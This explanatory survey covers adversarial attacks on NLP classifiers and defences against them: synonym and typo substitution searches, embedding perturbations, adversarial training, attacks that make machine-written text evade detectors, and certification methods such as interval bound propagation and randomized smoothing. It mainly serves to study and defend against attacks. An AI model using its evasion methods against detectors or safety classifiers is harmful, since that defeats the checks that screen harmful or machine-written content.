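*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a small version of BERT when each coordinate of the embeddings may shift by up to 0.001 or 0.002. By the paper's calibration, these shifts are 3% to 7% of the size of the nearest token swap, so the proofs don't cover any change to the text.

The choice of region affected Zhang and colleagues' results. Within the 0.002 limit, two of the model's attention heads, which determine how much each token influences the others, looked equally stable. When the regions were instead built from sets of five paraphrases, one head provably kept its main target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set, and the other in 0% to 57%.

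*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) proves a similar kind of robustness for classifiers that flag harmful inputs. Thapliyal notes that relating the radius to particular text edits requires a separate calibration. Without one, we can't tell whether a certified radius of 0.01, for example, covers even one typo.

### Returning to real text

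A training program can use a relaxed point directly, but an attacker usually has to submit text. The simplest way to convert the point back to text is to replace each perturbed embedding with the nearest token, but this can undo the whole perturbation. In the two-dimensional example, the midpoint (½, ½) is equally far from all three words. Whichever word the program picks, the loss $4xy$ drops from 1 to 0.

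Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, measured how often small perturbations lead to a different token at this step. They took one PGD step on the input embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, limiting the total shift to a length of 0.1. They then looked up the token whose embedding pointed in the direction most similar to each perturbed embedding. No tokens changed on any of the six tasks, and none came close to changing. The similarity to the original token was always at least 0.07 higher than to any other, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

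Perturbations of this size can still lower a model's scores substantially. Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on a model that had no adversarial training, and its average score over the six tasks fell from 55.2 to 37.5. Four of the attacks only shifted embeddings, mostly with the same limit of 0.1. Some took five or ten steps, so the perturbations were not the same ones that Liu and colleagues had rounded. Still, the results suggest that a model can be very sensitive to shifts that correspond to no change in the text.

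Larger perturbations do reach other tokens, but rounding can make them ineffective too. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding optimized embeddings to the nearest tokens typically returned the attack's loss to its starting level, because the rounding moved the embeddings too far for the attack to keep working. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) points out that the nearest token may also mean something different from the original word.

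Several methods keep the search closer to real words. *SemAttack* (2022) chooses the closest token from a permitted set after each round of optimization. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the perturbation to directions that lead from the original word toward other words, but the result can still stop partway to another word or combine several directions.

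Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty from the loss during the search. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_s w_s\ln w_s$, which is 0 when one word has all the weight. In the two-dimensional example, the hull's midpoint has an entropy of 0.69, so it scores $1-0.69\alpha$. Each real word scores 0, so the real words score higher than the midpoint once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.44. The penalty also seems to help in training. In one of their tests, a model trained with $\alpha=10$ kept 75.7% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 61.6% without the penalty.

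### Why character edits do not fit

All four regions require a fixed number of positions. Replacing a letter meets this requirement if the model takes characters as input, because only one embedding changes. Huang and colleagues could therefore use the same construction for typos as for synonyms.

Deleting a letter is different, because all the later letters move. When "actor" loses its first letter, all five positions change, and a region that allowed each of these changes separately would also contain 30 other combinations, such as "attor".

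With word pieces, even replacing a letter can break the assumption, since a typo can turn one token into several. A weighted average of single-token embeddings cannot turn one token into a longer sequence. The pieces' embeddings also may not be close to the original word's, because a model learns embeddings from how tokens are used, and tokens with similar spellings may be used differently.

The tokens a search chooses can also change when their text is tokenized again. One of Guo and colleagues' searches chose "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the model received those tokens instead. Such changes affected only about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) treats alternative splits as a separate perturbation set, in which the tokens change but the text stays the same.

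Some methods avoid part of the problem. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) first splits a word into pieces, then uses Gumbel-softmax to choose replacement pieces, penalizing changes in appearance and length. Geisler and colleagues give each position a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model attends to its token, so the number of tokens can change smoothly. Their method handles whole tokens, but not the way a typo changes how a word is split into tokens.

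Edit distance is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Fursov and colleagues trained a neural network on about two million pairs of texts to predict the distance, and used the prediction as a penalty in their attack. Their version counts changed words instead of characters. Changing only a few words can still make the original label wrong, as when the attack turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy".

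## What does it cost to train on real word substitutions, and does it work?

In discrete adversarial training, every altered input is real text that an attacker could submit. The main drawback is the compute needed to search for each altered example. The strongest search in the Yelp comparison, particle swarm, needed almost 29,000 model passes per successful attack. Developers can reduce the compute by attacking less often or by using less compute per attack.

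### How often to attack

In offline augmentation, the developer trains a model, attacks it once on each training example, and then trains a new model on the original and altered texts. The altered texts target the first model's weaknesses, which the new model may not share. In online training, the program attacks the current model at every training step, so the altered texts target the weaknesses the model has at that point. A compromise is to generate new examples before every epoch (one run through the training data).

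Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each attack takes $q$ forward passes, and training lasts $E$ epochs. The attacks require $qN$ forward passes offline and $qNE$ online. For the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, with up to 1,000 passes per attack and three epochs, that is up to 25 million passes offline and 75 million online. Ordinary training for three epochs needs only 75,000 forward passes, each followed by a backward pass.

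Generating new examples every epoch takes as many passes as online training if the program attacks every example each time, but the program can also attack only part of the data. Running the attacks before training also helps because many attacks use a sentence encoder or a second language model, which may not fit on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the model being trained. The drawback is that by the end of an epoch, the program is training the model on examples it made for an older version.

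### A2T, a cheaper version of TextFooler

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) presents A2T ("Attacking to Training"), a method that generates new adversarial examples every epoch. Its attack resembles TextFooler but needs far less computation. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes 208 passes on an IMDB review of average length before the first swap. A2T runs the review forward and backward once, then ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, averaging over the pieces of any word the tokenizer has split.

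For each word, A2T takes the 20 nearest neighbors from a precomputed synonym table and keeps those with the same part of speech. It uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to check that the sentence still means the same thing, whereas TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up to 9 GB of GPU memory. A2T may change at most 10% of the words. During training, each attack stops after 200 queries, fewer than TextFooler would need just to rank the words of that average review.

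In Yoo and Qi's timing test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Switching to gradient ranking reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988 seconds, about a third as long as TextFooler.

Each model trained normally for one epoch and then adversarially for three, with equal weight on the losses from original and altered texts. The program attacked only a share of the training set in each epoch and skipped any text on which the attack failed. Raising that share did not reliably make BERT more robust on IMDB.

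The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. On SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The BAE attack uses BERT to propose replacement words.

| Attack used for testing | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
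| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training clearly helped against the A2T attack. On IMDB it also helped against the other four attacks, although TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded on at least about two thirds of the reviews. On short film reviews and SNLI, it made little difference to any attack except A2T and, to a lesser extent, particle swarm. Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset, so a change of one or two points could be due to chance. The rise in TextFooler's success rate on Yelp was that small, so it is safer to read it as no improvement than as harm.

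A likely reason for the gap is that the other attacks search different perturbation sets. The original TextFooler doesn't limit how many words it changes, and its similarity rules are looser than A2T's. Some of its successes also change the correct label, so the remaining success rates overstate how often the model is wrong, but the table doesn't show by how much.

Yoo and Qi also tested the trained model on stored examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT. On Yelp, it correctly classified 87.2% of the stored TextFooler examples. But when they ran TextFooler against the trained model itself, 57.9% of the attacks succeeded, about the same rate as before the training. Stored examples are therefore a poor test of a defense, because a new search can easily find others that fool the model.

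Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and falling from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI. A variant called A2T-MLM, in which BERT proposes the substitutes, reduced clean accuracy to 93.1% on IMDB and 87.9% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which gives the model wrongly labeled training texts.

Some of A2T's benefit may come from training on more varied text. When Yoo and Qi added IMDB reviews that software had translated into German and back, the A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%, even though they used no attack to make the extra data.

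### Are random swaps good enough?

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared offline and online training using the same substitution set. They also trained other models on random substitutions to test whether the search was worth the computation.

The searched examples came from TextFooler and a new attack based on best-first search. In an illustration of the new attack, a film review has two possible word swaps. One lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and the other to 0.65. Greedy search picks the first, but only the second leads to texts that fool the model. Best-first search also starts with the 0.60 text, but it keeps the other in a queue ordered by probability. If every further swap in the first text gives a probability above 0.65, the search returns to the second.

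The attack also chooses which word to replace before choosing the substitute. It tries one random synonym at each position, picks a promising position, and then tries all the synonyms there. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so each step takes about 101 passes, compared with about 350 if it tried every swap.

Ivgi and Berant limited changes to 10% of the words and filtered the synonyms by part of speech, similarity of meaning, and how natural the result was, as scored by the language model GPT-2. They had graduate students label original and attacked texts. The students correctly labeled 98% of the original IMDB reviews and 96% of the attacked ones, so the substitutions mostly preserved the labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the students' accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%.

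Ivgi and Berant used BERT for IMDB and RoBERTa-large for BoolQ. During training, each attack could use up to 1,000 passes. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and training time as a multiple of ordinary training. A text counts as correct under attack only if neither best-first search nor TextFooler, with 2,000 passes each, can make the model get it wrong.

| Training examples | IMDB clean | IMDB under attack | IMDB time | BoolQ clean | BoolQ under attack | BoolQ time |
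|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× | 84.5% | 50.0% | 1× |
| 1 random variant per text, offline | 93.5% | 50.3% | 1.5× | 85.6% | 52.2% | 2.1× |
| 8 random variants per text, offline | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8.0× | 86.1% | 61.3% | 9.3× |
| TextFooler, offline | 93.4% | 49.0% | 56.1× | 86.5% | 61.5% | 8.6× |
| Best-first, offline | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60.0× | 85.8% | 62.3% | 63.2× |
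| TextFooler, online | 93.8% | 67.4% | 58.0× | 86.0% | 65.3% | 28.1× |
| Best of 1,000 random variants, online | 94.1% | 68.5% | 249.3× | 85.6% | 66.0% | 280.4× |
| Best-first, online | 94.2% | 78.9% | 270.7× | 86.5% | 68.7% | 215.9× |

On IMDB, training with eight random variants per review gave better results than either offline attack, in about a seventh of the training time. Generating the variants requires no model passes, so the extra time is spent training on more text. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of offline augmentation with searched examples "seems misguided".

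The comparison is less one-sided than that suggests, because the offline attacks supplied only one altered version of each text. A single random variant did worse than a single best-first example on both datasets, by 10 points on BoolQ. Random variants did well because they take so little computation that a developer can use many of them. Their advantage in training time disappeared in one case, on BoolQ, where offline TextFooler took slightly less time than eight random variants and gave almost the same accuracy under attack.

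Online training was much more effective than offline training. With TextFooler on IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 67.4%, with almost no extra training time. Best-first search added another 11.5 points, but training took nearly five times as long. If ordinary training took an hour, online training with best-first search would take more than 11 days. Because runs took so long, Ivgi and Berant trained each online model on IMDB and BoolQ only once, so small differences between those models mean little. None of the methods noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

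The benefit of searching for substitutions also depends on text length. Ivgi and Berant also used SST-2, which contains film-review excerpts averaging nine words. An excerpt's perturbation set contains about 28 texts on average, compared with roughly $2\times10^{64}$ for an IMDB review. Online best-first training raised accuracy under attack from 80.5% to 85.3%, while training on 12 random variants per excerpt raised it to 84.2%. Random sampling covers much of such a small set, so a search can add little.

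Robustness transferred well from one search method to another. The IMDB model's accuracy against the genetic attack, which was not used in training, rose from 54.1% to 81.9% after online best-first training. All the attacks in these tests used the same substitution set, whereas the other attacks in the A2T experiments used different substitutes and limits. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to resist many ways of searching one perturbation set and still fail on texts outside it.

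FreeLB perturbs embeddings instead of searching for words, which takes less time. It reached 62.5% accuracy under attack on IMDB in 1.8 times the ordinary training time. This was slightly better than training on eight random variants, and took less than a quarter of the time. On BoolQ, however, it reached only 55.8%.

### Scoring every synonym from one gradient

In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) make online training practical by using the gradient to choose both the word to replace and its substitute. Their method scores each permitted synonym with HotFlip's estimate, which is the length of the loss gradient at the original word times the distance the swap moves in the gradient's direction. That distance is the "projection" in the method's name.

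If the gradient is (2, 0), a synonym that moves the embedding by (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.2, while one that moves it by (0.4, 0) scores 0.8. The second swap moves the embedding less than half as far, but entirely in the direction that raises the loss.

The program finds the best synonym for each word and makes the swap with the highest score overall. It then recomputes the gradient on the new text and repeats, until the classifier makes a mistake or the program reaches its limit of a quarter of the words. Each round takes one backward pass.

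Wang and colleagues timed several attacks as they generated 200 adversarial examples from AG News. Against an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, their gradient-based attack took 29 seconds. A greedy attack that tests every synonym took 643 seconds, PWWS took 28,203, and an improved genetic attack took 47,142. At those rates, attacking all 120,000 AG News training items once would take about five hours with the gradient-based attack and more than six months with PWWS.

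The gradient attack was nearly as strong as the slower ones. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 31.0%, while PWWS reduced it to 30.0% and the genetic attack to 26.5%. HotFlip's estimate therefore seems to work better here than in searches over a whole vocabulary, perhaps because the permitted synonyms are fairly close to the original word.

For training, Wang and colleagues generate the examples online and add a third term to the loss:

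$$\tfrac12 L(x)+\tfrac12 L(x')+\tfrac12\,\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert$$

Here $x'$ is the altered text and $F$ gives the classifier's scores for all the labels before it turns them into probabilities. The last term, called logit pairing, penalizes any difference between the scores for the original and altered text, even when both predictions are correct.

On AG News, the trained LSTM had 88.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, up from 26.5%. On Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into ten topics, accuracy under the same attack rose from 5.5% to 67.5%. Clean accuracy on the full test sets fell by less than one point on both datasets.

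Logit pairing accounted for much of the gain in some models. A convolutional network on AG News kept 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack without the pairing term and 88.0% with it. Other additions from image research did not help. With TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training for image classifiers, the same network kept only 29.0%, about what it kept with no adversarial training.

These are the largest improvements in this section, but the evidence for them is limited. Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 texts per dataset, so each accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points, and they tested only convolutional and recurrent networks. However, three of their five test attacks query the model without relying on its gradients, so misleading gradients alone cannot explain the results.

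The method is also harder to apply to BERT. Ivgi and Berant point out that gradient-based swaps work poorly with word pieces, because a word and its synonym may have different numbers of pieces. A2T avoids this problem by using the gradient only to decide which words to try.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Some recent work trains classifiers to tell text written by a language model from text written by a person. Someone who wants to pass off machine-written text as their own can often evade such a detector easily by changing a few words or having another model paraphrase the text.

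*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) describes GREATER, a system that trains an attacker together with a detector of machine-generated text. The attacker has access only to the detector's output labels, so it uses a separate surrogate model to estimate which tokens matter most. It shifts the embeddings of those tokens by one gradient step on the surrogate, then uses the surrogate to find the real tokens that best fit the shifted input. It swaps these in one at a time, querying the detector after each swap, until the detector labels the text human-written. Finally, it restores every original token whose replacement the attack doesn't need.

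Against an ordinary detector, this attack succeeded on 96.6% of texts with an average of 63 queries, far fewer than the texts' average of 623 tokens. PWWS succeeded on 61.5% with about 1,200 queries.

After training, the average success rate across 16 attacks fell from 45.2% to 5.5%, and TextFooler's fell from 72.3% to 6.1%. But GREATER's own attack still succeeded on 46.1% of texts, which matters because an attacker can choose the strongest method available.

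Li and colleagues also compared training on fixed examples with training on examples that the attacker kept updating. After six epochs, a paraphraser that had not been used in training fooled the detector trained on fixed examples on 34.1% of texts and the one trained on updated examples on 3.5%. This gap is even larger than the one between Ivgi and Berant's offline and online models.

Allowing more queries during training also helped. Paraphrasing succeeded 10.8% of the time at the lowest query limit tested and 3.5% at the highest. Li and colleagues list the computation required among the method's main limitations, and they describe other languages as an open challenge. The detector's accuracy was 72.9% on German texts and 66.2% on Urdu texts, compared with 68.3% and 56.0% for an ordinary detector.

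GREATER was trained on 8,000 texts, and its robustness seems to depend on having plenty of data. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained detectors in a "few-shot" setting, using only dozens of labeled texts or slightly more. With so little data, earlier detectors, including GREATER, fell close to chance under the Humanize attack, which rewrites text to sound more human.

REACT replaces word swaps with rewrites by a language model. For each training text, it selects the passages from a growing collection that a surrogate detector scores as most human-like and most machine-like, and includes them in the prompt as examples to imitate and to avoid. Each rewrite takes only one query to the detector, so most of the computation moves from the classifier to the language model.

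REACT trains on the rewrite whether or not it fools the detector. Unlike a search for the worst case, it never compares many versions to find the one with the highest loss. Across four datasets, four attacks still succeeded on 10.0% of texts on average, 3.7 percentage points lower than for the best earlier detectors.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) makes a similar compromise for a classifier that detects harmful instructions hidden in other text. It calls an exhaustive search during training "clearly intractable" and tries two substitutes. One perturbs the text's feature vector, which the paper describes as a crude stand-in for real rewording. The other trains on paraphrases from a language model.

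### Classifiers in other languages

Attacks on English text rely on synonym dictionaries and sentence encoders that may be poor or missing in other languages. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five sentiment classifiers with six attacks designed for Arabic. One attack changed only conjunctions and reduced accuracy by up to 58%, while paraphrasing reduced it by 76% on average. Adversarial training made the models more robust overall but helped less against changes to individual characters.

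In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) used offline augmentation for Bangla sentiment classifiers. They trained five pretrained models on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on examples from all their attacks combined. The combined set worked best, though not by much. The BAE attack succeeded on 56.2% of texts after training on paraphrases and 51.7% after training on the combined set. For TextFooler, the figures were 33.5% and 30.9%.

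Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same attacks on models without adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results how much the training helped. In their tests, the choice of pretrained model made a bigger difference than the choice of training examples. Averaged over the three kinds of training, BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and on 64.2% against BanglishBERT, a model built specifically for Bangla.

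## Can a model be made safe against every allowed synonym at once?

The simplest way to make a classifier safe against synonyms is to give all synonyms the same embedding. "Perfect" and "spotless" would then be the same input, so swapping them could not change the answer. But synonyms form chains. If A can replace B and B can replace C, all three need the same embedding, even when A and C mean different things. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* calculates that, for a vocabulary of 50,000 words with up to eight substitutes each, one group would contain 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". When Dong and colleagues merged synonyms this way, their classifier labeled 71.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, with or without an attack, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary LSTM without an attack.

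Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps the embeddings separate and tries to prove that the differences between them cannot change the label.

### Pushing a box through the network

IBP starts from the box around each word's substitutes. It computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the next layer could take, then continues layer by layer up to the classifier's scores. For a linear layer that computes $h=b+\sum_r a_r x_r$, with each input $x_r$ between $\underline{x}_r$ and $\overline{x}_r$, the lower limit is

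$$\underline{h}=b+\sum_{a_r\ge 0}a_r\,\underline{x}_r+\sum_{a_r<0}a_r\,\overline{x}_r$$

In words, inputs with positive weights take their lowest values and inputs with negative weights take their highest. The upper limit does the reverse.

Take the three words from the two-dimensional example, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In their box, $x$ and $y$ each range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first layer computes

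$$h_1=1+x-y,\qquad h_2=x+y$$

The value of $h_1$ ranges from 0, at $x=0$ and $y=1$, to 2, at $x=1$ and $y=0$, and $h_2$ has the same range. If a ReLU follows, IBP applies it to both limits, which changes nothing here because neither is negative.

Now suppose the classifier outputs "positive" whenever $s=h_1+h_2-0.5$ is above zero. Adding the limits gives a range for $s$ of −0.5 to 3.5. The lower limit is negative, so IBP cannot certify the label. But the three words have scores of 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, so no swap changes the label. The bound is too low because IBP tracks each number's range but not how the numbers depend on each other, so it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs only at (0, 1), with the lowest $h_2$, which occurs only at (0, 0).

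This error compounds with depth. A layer that turns $(u,v)$ into $(u-v,\,u+v)$ multiplies the distance between any two points by $\sqrt2$, but IBP doubles the width of both ranges. After 12 such layers, without activation functions, the true ranges are 64 times their original width and the IBP ranges are 4,096 times. The standard BERT has 12 layers, each more complicated than this one. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP's bounds for BERT were too loose to use.

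### Training on the worst output

IBP certifies a text if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. For training, the program combines these scores into one worst-case output and computes its loss, $u(x,y)$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)}(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,u(x,y)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the worst case counts. Unlike the result of a search over real texts, $u$ is never below the inner maximum. Reducing $u$ therefore limits the loss on every permitted text, including those that no search would find. It also teaches the network to keep its ranges narrow, which makes the bounds tighter.

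Computing the bound takes about two forward passes, however many texts the perturbation set contains. For IMDB reviews, the median set contains $10^{31}$ texts. Training starts with very small boxes and gradually enlarges them. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, using full-sized boxes from the start lowered a convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 points.

The table shows that paper's results on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

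| Model and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, 4 random variants per text | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns. For the convolutional network trained with IBP, the columns differ by less than a percentage point. For the one trained on random variants, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, because IBP's bounds are very loose for a network not trained to keep them tight. The LSTM does worse than the convolutional network, possibly because it processes words one after another, so the errors can grow over many steps.

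The main drawback is lower clean accuracy, which fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for a simpler model on SNLI. The IMDB network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The gain in guaranteed accuracy over merging synonyms is also modest. Dong and colleagues' merged classifier is correct on 71.3% of reviews whichever allowed synonyms the attacker uses, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network and 63.0% for the LSTM.

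Huang and colleagues used IBP with a limit on the number of swaps. They tested film-review sentences on every version with up to three synonym swaps. The IBP-trained model classified all versions correctly for 76.5% of the sentences, compared with 74.6% for the model trained against HotFlip. On the original sentences, its accuracy was lower, at 81.7% compared with 85.0%. The benefit was small because no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so HotFlip missed few harmful ones. With typos, a sentence could have more than a million versions, and the benefit was much larger.

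The starting embeddings matter too. When Huang and colleagues started from embeddings that place synonyms closer together, the share of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2 percentage points.

### Training inside the hull without a proof

Two methods avoid IBP's loose bounds by giving up the proof. Both train on points in the convex hull of each word's substitutes.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from Zhou and colleagues, replaces each word's embedding with a random mixture of its synonyms' embeddings. Its basic objective is the average loss over these mixtures:

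$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[L(\theta,\hat{x},y)\Big],\qquad \hat{x}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,e_j,\quad w_i\sim\text{Dirichlet}$$

The program then adjusts the weights $w$ by gradient steps to raise the loss, and trains the model on the points these steps pass through. DNE makes a prediction by drawing 16 random mixtures of the input and averaging the model's predictions on them, giving more weight to confident ones.

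If an attacker has already replaced "perfect" with "spotless", DNE will mix the synonyms of "spotless", some of which may not be synonyms of "perfect". Zhou and colleagues therefore include synonyms of synonyms during training, with smaller weights. Without this step, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB fell by 45 points. Removing the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points, and using one mixture instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4 points.

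With DNE, an LSTM kept 77.2% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, compared with 64.3% for IBP and 0% for ordinary training. On unaltered text, the DNE model's accuracy was 88.2%, only 1.6 points below that of the ordinary LSTM.

Dong and colleagues' Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) searches for the worst mixture instead of sampling at random:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{w}\; L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,\hat{x})\big)-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(w_i)\Big]$$

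The KL term measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the original text $x$ and the mixture $\hat{x}$. The last term is the entropy penalty, averaged over the text's $n$ words. It affects only the choice of $w$, not the update to the model. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=4$ and ran ten search steps.

Dong and colleagues report that an LSTM on IMDB had 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. The genetic attack used the same rules as in the IBP table, but the 79.0% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while IBP's 63.0% is a guaranteed minimum.

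Much of ASCC's robustness seems to be in the embeddings. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from a model trained with ASCC and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. This LSTM kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard embeddings. ASCC may therefore work partly by moving synonyms closer together, which is a milder form of merging them.

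Both methods have been tried on BERT, with mixed results. On IMDB, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, below that of the ASCC-trained LSTM. On SNLI, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under a genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

### Voting over random copies

Randomized smoothing can prove robustness without examining the network's layers. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. The proof covers only that label, so the classifier's answer on any single copy may still change. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms, and RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues, 2021) makes them by hiding random words.

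For masking, the proof consists of counting. Suppose a news item has $n=44$ words, each copy shows only $k=4$ of them, and 95% of the copies get the label "sports". An attacker then replaces $d$ words. Copies that hide all the replaced words look the same as before, so the share of copies that can change is at most

$$1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For five replaced words this is 39%, so "sports" still gets at least 56% of the vote. For six it is 46%, so the guaranteed share drops just below half. The certificate therefore covers any five replacements.

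SAFER's proof depends on how much the lists of random replacements overlap. If the lists for "perfect" and "spotless" share 90% of their words, swapping one for the other can change at most 10% of the randomized copies, and $d$ such swaps can change at most $1-0.9^d$ of them. Dong and colleagues put the average number of versions of an IMDB review at $6^{108}$, equivalent to 108 replaceable words with six options each. If an attacker could swap all 108, the lists would have to overlap by about 99.4% to keep a 95% vote above half.

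Lists overlap that much only if whole clusters of linked words share them, which brings back the problem of chains. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* finds that SAFER's random replacements connect many unrelated words, and that SAFER gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's method, CISS, smooths the model's internal representation of the text instead of the words themselves. It certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

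Smoothing also adds computation to each prediction. There are 135,751 ways to choose four visible words out of 44, so the program estimates the vote from a sample. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a label's true share is at least 95% takes at least 135 copies, all with that label. Sixteen unanimous copies, the number DNE uses, would show only that the share is at least 65%.

Random synonym replacement also gives weak protection unless the certified margin is large enough. Zhou and colleagues trained an LSTM on text with random synonym replacements, then averaged its predictions over copies of each input altered the same way. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, its accuracy fell to 8.1%.

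### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks whose outputs change slowly as the embeddings change. Their growth bound matrix $M$ has an entry for every pair of an output $i$ and an input coordinate $j$. Each entry is at least as large as the steepest slope of that output along that coordinate. If the input shifts by $\delta$, then

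$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training minimizes $(1-\beta)L+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}$. Computing the penalty doesn't require a list of synonyms, but certifying a text still requires knowing how far its words can move.

On IMDB, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) kept 76.8% accuracy under PWWS, 77.8% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under particle swarm search. Its clean accuracy was 89.6%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. On Yahoo! Answers, a BiLSTM kept 67.0% to 68.6% under the three attacks. Convolutional networks gave similar results. S4, a newer type of recurrent network, was less robust, keeping 42.6% to 52.6% on IMDB across the attacks.

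The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is accuracy under one attack, and another attack, PWWS, lowered the same model's accuracy further. They give no certified accuracy in the usual sense. For the BiLSTM, they also compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, so it does not bound the effect of a swap in the middle of a review.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as an upper limit on the second derivatives, their bound is

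$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Although they describe this certificate as tighter, it cannot be tighter for the same network, because it adds a nonnegative term to a bound that already holds without it. Penalizing curvature could still make training more effective.

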